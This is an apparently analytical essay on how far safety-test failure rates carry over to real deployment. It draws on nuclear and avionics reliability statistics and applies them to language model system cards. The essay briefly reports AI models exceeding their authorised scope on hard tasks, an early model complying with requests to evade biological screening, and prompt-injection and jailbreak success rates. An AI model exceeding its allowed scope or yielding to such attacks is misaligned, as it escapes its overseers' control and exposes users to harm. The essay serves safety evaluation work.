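Relative entropy, KL(Q‖P), is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q(x) ln w(x). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose we record each input together with whether the model failed on it. The relative entropy between test records and deployment records is still KL(Q‖P), because f is the same for both. If we then delete the inputs and keep only the outcomes, the relative entropy can't rise, since throwing away information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. This leaves

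p_Q ln(p_Q/p_P) + (1 - p_Q) ln((1 - p_Q)/(1 - p_P)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

The upper limit is the largest p_Q that satisfies this inequality, which a computer can find by trial and error.

If 30,000 tests produce no failures, the zero-failure bound on p_P is 0.01% at 95% confidence. Each of the four limits rises with p_P when p_P is small, so substituting 0.01% for p_P in any of them gives a 95% upper bound on p_Q.

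| Assumed limit on the shift | Upper limit on p_Q after 30,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to claim 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| w(x) at most 10 | 0.1% | 30,000 |
| TV at most 0.01 | 1.01% | Impossible |
| χ² at most 1 | About 1% | About 3 million |
| KL at most 1 nat | About 16% | More than e^1000 |

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01, no amount of testing can bring the limit below 1%, because the formula adds 0.01 to whatever failure rate the tests show. With a χ² of 1, a limit of about 0.1% requires p_P, the failure rate under the test distribution, to be about one in a million, because the limit depends on the square root of p_P. With one nat of relative entropy, a 0.1% limit requires 0.001 × ln(0.001/p_P) to reach about 1, so p_P must be smaller than e^-1000. The number of failure-free tests needed to show this has more than 430 digits.

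Each of these limits is the tightest possible given the information it uses, because a shift can reach it by making the inputs on which the model fails more common and all other inputs proportionally rarer. Suppose a model always fails on 0.01% of test inputs and never on the rest, and those failing inputs make up 1.01% of real use. They are 101 times as common as in testing, but TV is only 0.01, χ² is 1 and the relative entropy is 0.04 nats. All three measures average over all inputs, so a large change in a very small group has little effect on them.

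A χ² of 1 allows a failure rate in use about 100 times the rate in the test. Someone reweighting test results would not find this χ² alarming, because it roughly halves the effective sample size, from 30,000 to 15,000.

Shifts in real use could easily be larger than the ones in the table. In the earlier example of 100 features that were each more common in real use than in the test, the relative entropy is 8.2 nats, and the upper limit on p_Q after 30,000 clean tests is 92%. The upper limits from the other three measures are at least as high.

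The ratio limit therefore gives the most useful numbers, but the developer must vouch that it holds for every input. Reliability engineers have developed a version that needs a ratio only for each of a few classes of input.

### Testing the software that shuts down reactors

A nuclear plant's protection system has to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and they express reliability as the probability of failure on demand. One way to estimate it is to simulate thousands of demands and count the failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, attaches conditions to this method. As Bishop and Povyakalo list them for systems that rarely face a demand, they are:

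1. The test inputs have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. Test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. No test case fails.

Condition 1 is that P equals Q, an assumption that reports of AI safety tests often leave unstated. Bishop and Povyakalo argue that nuclear engineers can meet the other four conditions. The software restarts from the same state after each shutdown, which makes the runs independent, and failures are easy to detect. Demonstrating the required failure rates already takes thousands of tests. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and restart the whole series.

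For the computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, testers simulated 5,000 demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. A system that failed exactly that often would have a 0.7% chance of passing all 5,000. For Hinkley Point C, the energy company EDF proposed ten times as many tests, 50,000 on the final software release, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If none failed, they would support a failure rate just below one in 10,000 at 99% confidence. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, ONR (2024), inspected earlier functional tests of the Hinkley Point C system in March 2024 and noted that testing is a significant part of its safety case.

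To meet condition 1, engineers need the operational profile, which is how often each class of demand occurs in real operation. A study published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, based its test conditions on a reactor's risk assessment, which describes the accident sequences that would require the safety system. Few AI developers have anything comparable. Even in a nuclear plant, the frequencies are uncertain. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a scenario that engineers expect once in a million demands but that might occur once in 10,000. If the tests match the expected frequency, the bound could be about 100 times too low.

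### A bound for classes of demand

Bishop and Povyakalo's remedy is a bound that works for any profile. Suppose class i receives n_i tests and makes up a share p_i of real demands, and the system fails on a fraction f_i of demands in that class. The probability that every test passes is the product of (1 - f_i)^n_i over all classes. Since 1 - f is never more than e^-f, this probability is at most

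exp(-Σ n_i f_i).

If Σ n_i f_i is greater than ln(1/α), a clean result therefore has a probability below α. A tester who accepts that chance of error can conclude from a clean result that Σ n_i f_i is at most ln(1/α). The deployment failure rate is

p_Q = Σ p_i f_i = Σ (p_i/n_i) n_i f_i.

Replacing each p_i/n_i by the largest of them gives

p_Q ≤ max(p_i/n_i) ln(1/α).

Bishop and Povyakalo derive the same formula less directly, by filling a failure "bin" for each class, starting with the most damaging. When the tests match the profile, p_i/n_i is 1/n for every class, where n is the total number of tests, and the bound at 95% confidence is the usual 3/n. Otherwise the bound is 3W/n, where W is the highest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests. This is the same ratio limit, applied to classes instead of individual inputs.

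The worked example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. The tests match the expected usage profile, so the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Then ten percentage points of real use move from the most common class to the rarest.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of use after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
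| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

The formula multiplies the bound by 51, to 5.1%. That figure is a little too cautious, because e^-f is a poor approximation to 1 - f when f is large. Six clean tests can rule out only failure rates above 39% in that class, so the exact bound is 39% of 10.2%, or 4.0%.

In effect, most of the tests no longer count. Only 3,000/51, or about 59, still fit the new profile. These are the six from class 3, plus enough from the other classes to keep the proportions right. Bishop and Povyakalo's analysis justifies an earlier rule of thumb, which was to discard tests that didn't match a new profile.

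They also criticise a formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) Σ p_i²/n_i, because it can give a bound that is too low. A tester gets the same formula by putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula, the shortcut that failed earlier for long coding sessions. For the five classes it gives 0.6%, but the correct bound is 4.0%.

#### Adding tests before the shift

A tester can allow for shifts in usage with few extra tests by adding them to the right classes. If the tester expects that class 3 might grow by up to ten percentage points, 300 more clean tests of that class (10% of 3,000) keep its contribution within the original 0.1%. If another class grows by ten points instead, the bound rises to at most 0.23%. With 300 more tests in every class, 1,500 in all, the 0.1% bound holds even if any class grows by up to ten points. Without this targeting, the tester would have to increase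 the tests in every class proportionally until class 3 had enough, which would take about 153,000 tests.

A tester who knows almost nothing about the usage profile needs more tests. If any single class could make up all of real use, each class needs about 3,000 failure-free tests of its own to support a failure-rate bound of 0.1%. That is 15,000 tests for five classes, and about three billion for the million or so combinations of 20 yes-or-no features.

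#### Failure rates within a class

The formula allows the p_i to change but not the f_i. It assumes, for example, that the system fails on the same fraction of class 3 demands in operation as in the test. If class 3 is burst pipes, this could be wrong because the simulated bursts may be mostly large and the real ones mostly small. The assumption also failed for the earlier medical questions, because more of the real ones concerned doses for children.

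A tester who doubts that the failure rates will stay fixed can assume a limit on how much they will rise. If no class's failure rate more than doubles, the bound doubles. But the clean tests are no more evidence for a twofold limit than for a tenfold one, so the tester needs some other reason to believe the limit.

Software engineers sometimes have another option, because they can see which parts of a program run. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses segments of code as its classes instead of types of input. One example is a program with a branch that leads to two equally long segments. If testing uses each segment half the time and real use then goes to one of them 99% of the time, the bound doesn't rise. If testing was split 99 to 1 and real use is even, it rises 17-fold. The bound based on types of input rises about 2-fold in the first case and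 50-fold in the second.

Bishop gets the lower figures by assuming that a fault is equally likely in any line of code and averaging over its possible locations. The method also assumes that each fault sits in one segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. These assumptions are debatable for ordinary programs, and Bishop acknowledges this about the last one. They have no obvious counterpart in a neural network, where the same weights typically handle many kinds of request.

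### Very high reliability

A few thousand tests can support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, and tens of thousands can support one in 10,000. Some systems need far lower rates, such as critical equipment in civil aviation, which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that this requirement is reasonable because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They also argue that testing cannot demonstrate such a low rate, even if the test conditions match real use perfectly.

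Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, in the sense of giving equal weight to every possible rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can claim only an even chance that the next 1,000 will also pass without one. To claim an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to see no failures for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

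A more optimistic prior helps only by assuming the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), do a similar calculation for a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, so its average time to failure must be ten billion hours. A single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

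Both papers consider whether fixing faults as they appear could reach the required reliability faster. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system on which testing for about 12 times as long raised the estimated average time to failure by a factor of 3.6. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from another program's improvement and find that it would reach their target after 23 fixes, with the last fault taking 340,000 years to find.

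#### Reliability from an untestable assumption

Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of Butler and Finelli's paper, devotes most of its argument to this assumption of independence. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

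A feasible test also can't show that the versions are independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at three in ten billion per hour, more than 300 times too low. Similarly, the assumption about a shift in usage allows a strong claim from a feasible number of tests, but those tests can't check the assumption.

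#### How far the limits apply

Butler and Finelli's enormous test times come partly from the speed of a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system received only one input a month and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. A language model can also answer a great many test prompts in parallel, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle than it was for avionics. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing allows very extensive simulated testing of software in general, and that the main doubts then concern whether the test equipment and the check for failures can be trusted.

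Littlewood and Strigini also say that their earlier paper was commonly misread as claiming that no one can ever demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They meant that the evidence needed for each claim depends on the system. UK nuclear guidelines did set a fixed limit, and did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This forces designers to add separate safety systems instead of relying on one very good program. Requirements have since become harder to meet. Littlewood and Strigini report that Sizewell B's protection system needed a failure probability of one in ten million, and that the later UK EPR design, now being built at Hinkley Point C, needed one in a billion.

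Regulators disagree about what to do when testing can't reach the target. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level. The avionics standard gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability, on the ground that their results don't merit confidence, and relies instead on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that this replaces a demonstration nobody can give with another method that is also insufficient.

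### What conservative Bayesian methods relax

Since tests alone can't support such claims, engineers add what they know from design reviews and earlier products. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates, and few people have one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a part of the prior that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

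Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this to self-driving vehicles. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault at all, and it then handles 1,000 demands without a mishap. Let y be the probability that a faulty system would have got through those 1,000. It would get through 6,000 with probability y⁶, so the probability of a mishap in the next 5,000 is

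0.1(y - y⁶)/(0.9 + 0.1y).

This is greatest when y is about 0.69, which means a fault that causes a mishap once in 2,700 demands. A fault that caused mishaps more often would probably have caused one already, and a fault that caused them less often would probably not cause one in the next 5,000 demands. The maximum is 6%, so the engineers can be at least 94% confident that those 5,000 demands will be free of mishaps, whatever the rest of their prior looks like.

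The zero-failure bound for 1,000 tests is 0.3%, which allows an average of 15 mishaps in 5,000 demands. Most of the improvement comes from the 90% prior, which already guaranteed 90% confidence before any testing. That kind of prior is plausible for a simple emergency brake, but Bishop and colleagues don't think it is generally plausible for a self-driving car's main control functions, which are complex and depend on machine learning. They also note that the first Ariane 5 rocket had an expensively verified control system that was certain to destroy it.

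The 5,000 demands may also arrive quickly. With a constant fleet, one year without a mishap supports this level of confidence for the next five years. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, a first year without a mishap supports it for only about another year and a half. A single mishap removes this confidence, because the system certainly has a fault.

Conservative methods can also work without assuming that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. In the extreme case, a system either fails every test in a run or passes all of them. If its failure rate is 10%, it has a 90% chance of passing any number of tests, so 3,000 clean results are no stronger evidence than one. Their method lets assessors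 state how much they doubt independence and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that doubt. They find that ignoring such doubts can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

But Salako and Zhao still draw the test demands from the operational profile, and Bishop and colleagues' model assumes that neither the vehicle nor its mode of use changes. For self-driving cars on public roads, they expect this assumption to hold only for short periods between upgrades. Language models also receive updates, and their users find new tasks for them.

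Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that moves to a new environment. The assessor must then state a further belief about how the failure rate there compares with the old one, such as how confident they are that the new roads are no harder. If the new roads are in fact easier, the old record gives a cautious estimate. The method keeps the conclusion within what the stated beliefs and the data support, but the assessor must base the belief about the new roads on something other than the old mileage.

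## Assumptions behind reported failure rates for language models

A language model's system card reports failure rates on inputs that the developer chose, so anyone applying those rates to real use has to judge how the test inputs compare with real ones. People typically assume that the test resembles real use, that it is harder than real use, that failure rates within a topic stay the same for other users and wordings, or that rare failures follow a curve that testers can extrapolate. Any of these assumptions could be false and the test results would be the same.

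### Rates in recent system cards

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model withstood 99.79% of prompt injection attacks by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, up from 96.23%. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The model also withstood 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The failure rates on these tests were therefore 0.21% and 0.01%.

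The precision of a reported failure rate depends on the number of attempts. A rate of 0.01% could come from one failure in 10,000 attempts or 100 in a million. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 0.047% in the first case and 0.012% in the second.

The 0.21% is an average per query, and real attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's test of longer jailbreak conversations accounts for repeated attempts by passing the model only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

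OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports how often models exceeded their authorised scope when faced with a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Zero failures in 100 independent cases would bound Astra's failure rate on similar tasks at 3%, and zero in 1,000 would bound it at 0.3%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

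Anthropic tests its models on requests that break its usage policy. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of these requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. It therefore failed on about 2.2% of them, nearly three times the older model's 0.8%.

Some published failure rates have error bars, such as the 95% confidence intervals OpenAI reports for its results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. These intervals account for chance in which prompts were included in the set, but not for how much those prompts differ from what real users write.

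### That the test represents real use

Formally, this assumption is that P(x) = Q(x) for every input x, which makes p_Q equal to p_P. The two rates could also match if overcounted and undercounted failures happened to cancel out, but a tester can't rely on that.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, pointed out that evaluators have to assume their tasks are a good proxy for real ones. They wrote that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, we can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. Real tasks don't come from the set, so predicting performance on them requires the proxy assumption.

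A measured failure rate can depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. When Project Naptime changed the scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A safety tester who used the original scaffolding and counted each exploit as a failure would have reported a 5% failure rate, even though attackers with better scaffolding could use the model to exploit every bug in the benchmark.

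Developers sometimes choose test conditions to match real use. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which make the model think least before it answers, because these account for the vast majority of usage. That makes sense for estimating an average, but it leaves the remaining usage untested. If 5% of use were at higher settings, 3,000 tests without a failure at the lowest settings would still leave an upper limit of 5.1% for all use, because they couldn't rule out failure in any of that 5%. For capability tests, OpenAI wanted an upper bound and used the highest setting.

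For Astra, OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are probably a good guide to how OpenAI's staff use Codex. Applying the result to a hospital or a small shop means also assuming that their tasks resemble those of an AI company.

The mismatch between test set and usage is clearer for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it generally. Few of those partners' requests are likely to resemble a test set that covers self-harm and illegal drugs. The 2.2% is a fair measure of how the model handles such requests, but a poor estimate of how often it failed the partners.

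A developer can check the assumption by grading a random sample of real inputs. Suppose the test failure rate is 0.2% and 3,000 real inputs produce 15 failures. If the two rates were equal, the developer would expect six failures and would see 15 or more only about 0.1% of the time. Before release, the only real inputs available are from past use, so this check also relies on future use being similar.

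### That the test is harder than real use

Developers often make their tests difficult on purpose. OpenAI warns readers not to treat its tests for users under 18, which focus on difficult cases, as estimates of how often the problems occur in typical use. It gives a similar warning about the tests of its image models, which used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI does not claim in either warning that the rate in real use is lower, but a reader who accepts that P and Q differ could easily infer this and treat the test rate as a ceiling (p_Q ≤ p_P).

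The likelihood ratio w(x) shows what the assumption requires. If the test covers every kind of real input, w averages to 1 over the test distribution, and

p_Q - p_P = E_P[(w(x) - 1) f(x)] = Cov_P(w, f).

The test rate is therefore an upper bound on p_Q exactly when this covariance is zero or negative. This means the model must not, on balance, fail more on inputs that are more common in use than in the test. If the test leaves out part of real use, failures on the omitted inputs raise p_Q further.

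Developers usually judge how hard a test case is by how earlier models did on it. OpenAI built its main benchmark for Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly. For an earlier model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI started from an academic set of jailbreak tests and removed the examples on which all its models had been consistently safe, because scores on the full set were close to perfect. A new model might fail on the examples OpenAI removed.

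Suppose a company builds a test entirely from jailbreak attempts, which its old model handled badly. It then trains a new model that resists jailbreaks but often deletes files during long software tasks.

| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of use | Old model fails on | New model fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 100% | 1% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 0% | 97% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
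| Long software tasks | 0% | 2% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Failure rate in the test | | | 30% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate in use | | | 0.31% | 0.61% |

The old model failed almost 100 times as often on the test as in real use, so its test failure rate was a very safe upper bound on its failure rate in use. The new model's test failure rate is 60 times lower than the old model's, but its failure rate in use is twice the old model's and exceeds its own test rate. The test is still hard in the sense its designers intended, since the new model fails more often on jailbreaks than on ordinary chat. But the test doesn't include the tasks that cause nearly all the failures in use.

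New models sometimes do worse on tasks their predecessors handled. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of that model which, with its external biological filters off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening. The comparable version of GPT-6 Astra did not have this problem. A test that kept only prompts on which earlier models had failed could easily have dropped these requests. OpenAI fixed the fault after SecureBio reported it, and versions with full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so the fault would probably not have reached users.

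Developers who discard prompts that earlier models passed can keep a random sample of them and, with little extra work, check whether a new model fails on any. If the new model fails on 1% of the discarded prompts, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The sample can't reveal failures on kinds of request that were never in the pool, such as the software tasks in the table. To find those failures, the developer needs graded examples of real use.

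### That rates carry over within a topic

System cards often divide results by topic, and a reader might combine those rates with the share of real use that each topic receives. For a topic t, let f_P(t) be the average failure probability over test inputs on that topic, and f_Q(t) the average over real inputs on it. The assumption is that f_P(t) = f_Q(t) for every topic, in which case

p_Q = Σ Q(t) f_P(t).

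This assumption failed in the earlier example about medicine doses for children. It can also fail because of who asks, how they phrase the question or the surrounding context. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. Another company that builds a product on the model writes its own system prompt, so a failure rate measured on Anthropic's site may not apply to that product, even on the same topic.

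A developer can rely less on the assumption by testing smaller groups separately, but the number of tests grows quickly. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. Supporting a failure rate of at most 0.1% in each combination would take 336,000 tests in total, all without a failure, and the users within each combination would still differ from one another.

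Rewording an instruction can greatly change a language model's measured performance. As TAIRC's *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* recounts, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with more than 5,000 paraphrased instructions. In 21 of the 25 tasks in their main analysis, changing the instruction made a statistically significant difference to performance. For 15 tasks, they found pairs of instructions that tended to produce opposite rankings of the models. These tests measured ability, not safety, but the results of a safety test that phrases each request in only one way could also depend on the wording.

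#### How real prompts differ between groups

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures how much real prompts vary with time, user group and place. It uses 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access in exchange for sharing their data. The study grouped them by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

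They then set up 192 comparisons, each with three small open models. In a typical comparison, they trained one copy of a model on prompts and responses from Tokyo and another copy, called the oracle, on data from California. Both copies answered the same 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which the oracle won. It averaged 73% but varied greatly with the kind of shift. MAUVE, in the table below, measures how similar two sets of prompts are on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of the whole dataset scored 0.96 against each other.

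| Difference between the first copy's training data and the test prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Oracle won | Other copy won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The 73% is not a failure rate, because an oracle can win a contest in which both responses are acceptable. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the contests that didn't end in a tie, and by that standard the effect of time was modest. Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so their results provide little evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests. They also compared two models on the same prompts, whereas a safety tester wants to know how one model does on different prompts.

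The results suggest that similarity between prompts is a poor guide to performance, so it is not enough reason to assume that failure rates match. The example of odd and even prompt lengths had already shown this in theory. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the loss rate was about twice as high across user groups. The design may explain part of this difference. In the time comparisons both copies learned from the same early months, while in the user-group comparisons they learned from different people. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often reused templates, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts.

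A more direct check is to test the same model on the same topic with questions from different groups of people. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 medical questions from staff and on 30 of 1,000 from patients. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear about 0.2% of the time, so the developer should stop using the staff rate for patients. If failures were ten times rarer, the counts would be one and three, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference in rare failures may require tens of thousands of prompts from each group.

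### That the tail can be extrapolated

A model that passes a test of 1,000 prompts may later receive a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting failures at a larger scale than anyone has tested. The method uses the fact that a prompt with no observed failure can still have a small, measurable probability of producing one. This "elicitation probability", f(x), is the probability that prompt x produces one kind of bad behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas.

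The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = -ln(-ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of many distributions.
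4. To forecast the worst prompt among n, set S(ψ) to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back to a probability.

If each probability is written as a power of ten, the fitted line means that the exponent shrinks in size by the same fraction each time the group of top prompts becomes ten times smaller. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6 and the top 0.1% have at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the line it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^-2.67, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

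To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to make forecasts, which they checked against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts and checked against 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The forecasts understated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

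That is good accuracy for predicting events that the test never produced. But the 90,000 prompts came from the same source as the 900. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries have the same distribution, and say they did not study shifts between the two. So the method assumes both that P = Q and that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. The line is fitted to only ten prompts, and they acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail.

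A developer can allow for a limited shift between test and use. If no prompt is more than W times as common in use as in the test, the share of real prompts above any score is at most W times the share in the test, so the developer can use the forecast for Wn prompts instead of n. With W equal to 10 and 10,000 real prompts, the worst case in the example rises from one in 460 to one in 60.

A new kind of attack has no such limit. In the same example, the fitted line implies roughly a one-in-eight chance of any harmful response in 100,000 prompts. Suppose that after release someone publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and 0.1% of prompts use it. The ten highest scores in the original test would not reflect this jailbreak, but about 100 of the 100,000 prompts would use it, and about 50 of those would produce harmful responses.

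Better statistics can't remove this dependence on the input distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated probabilities as small as one in a billion for small models, from only 65,536 runs each. The best methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output and reweighted the results, and the estimates were checked with more than four billion random inputs. Both the estimates and the check required an exact mathematical description of the inputs, such as a rule that draws each word independently from a fixed list. No one can write such a description of what users will ask. Wu and Hilton stress that a shift in inputs can make rare failures much more likely, especially if an attacker chooses the shift.

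As use grows, a developer can check a forecast by seeing whether the worst prompts in the first 10,000 real conversations fall near the fitted line. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts in real time, which would make them less vulnerable to shifts. But updating would not have given any warning of the jailbreak before people began to use it.

### When these assumptions are reasonable

One defence of the four assumptions is that they are ordinary engineering judgement. Nobody can test next month's inputs, so engineers have to extrapolate to release anything. Nuclear engineers, for example, have to assume that their simulated emergencies resemble real ones. On this view, requiring proof of the assumptions would hold language models to a standard that no other technology meets.

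For many uses of language models that defence is fair, because the claim leaves a wide margin for error. Suppose a shop will accept a chatbot that gives wrong refund advice up to 1% of the time, and 30,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 0.01% on the test failure rate. The 1% claim holds even if the questions that cause failures are 100 times as common among customers as in the test. If the shop instead wanted to claim a rate of 0.01%, the same tests would not support the claim if those questions were even slightly more common among customers.

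Comparisons between models can also remain valid under a shift that would make an absolute failure rate inaccurate. According to *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that models which did better on familiar images usually did better on unfamiliar ones, though the pattern was weaker in some datasets. But Mizrahi and colleagues reversed model rankings by rewording instructions. Using a test only to choose between two models is therefore easier to justify than quoting its failure rate, but developers should still try more than one wording.

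The defence is much weaker when a single failure could be a disaster or when someone is looking for failures. If a chatbot gives bad refund advice, customers complain and the shop corrects it, but attackers look for the inputs on which the developer's assumptions are wrong and don't report what they find. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and they considered it extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important threats. In an earlier paper, they argued that developers should state and justify their assumptions as part of any argument that a system is safe.

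Judgement also deserves more trust when it has been checked against past results. A developer who has compared several models' failure rates in testing with their later rates in use knows roughly how much the two tend to differ, and can widen the claimed range accordingly.

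## How well past conversations predict failures after release

OpenAI has compared forecast and actual failure rates for models in its GPT-5 series. It made the forecasts with the simulation method of Williams and colleagues, in which a new model replies to conversations that people had with an older one. This directly tests the assumption that recent use resembles future use. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the rate after release, but one was too low by a factor of 21.

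### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has four steps.

1. Cut recent conversations off at a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply.
2. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
3. Fix a set of grading instructions for each kind, and calculate the share of replies that fail. This share is the forecast.
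4. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

The test distribution P therefore consists of past conversations with the old model, and the deployment distribution Q consists of later conversations with the new one. Real users wrote all the user messages in the test, but the earlier replies in each conversation came from the old model. The new model might have replied differently, and the user might then have asked something else. Williams and colleagues generated only one reply per conversation because simulating several didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

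Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both before and after release. Any kind of failure it misses is absent from both rates, so a close match shows only that the simulation predicted the rate of failures the grader can detect.

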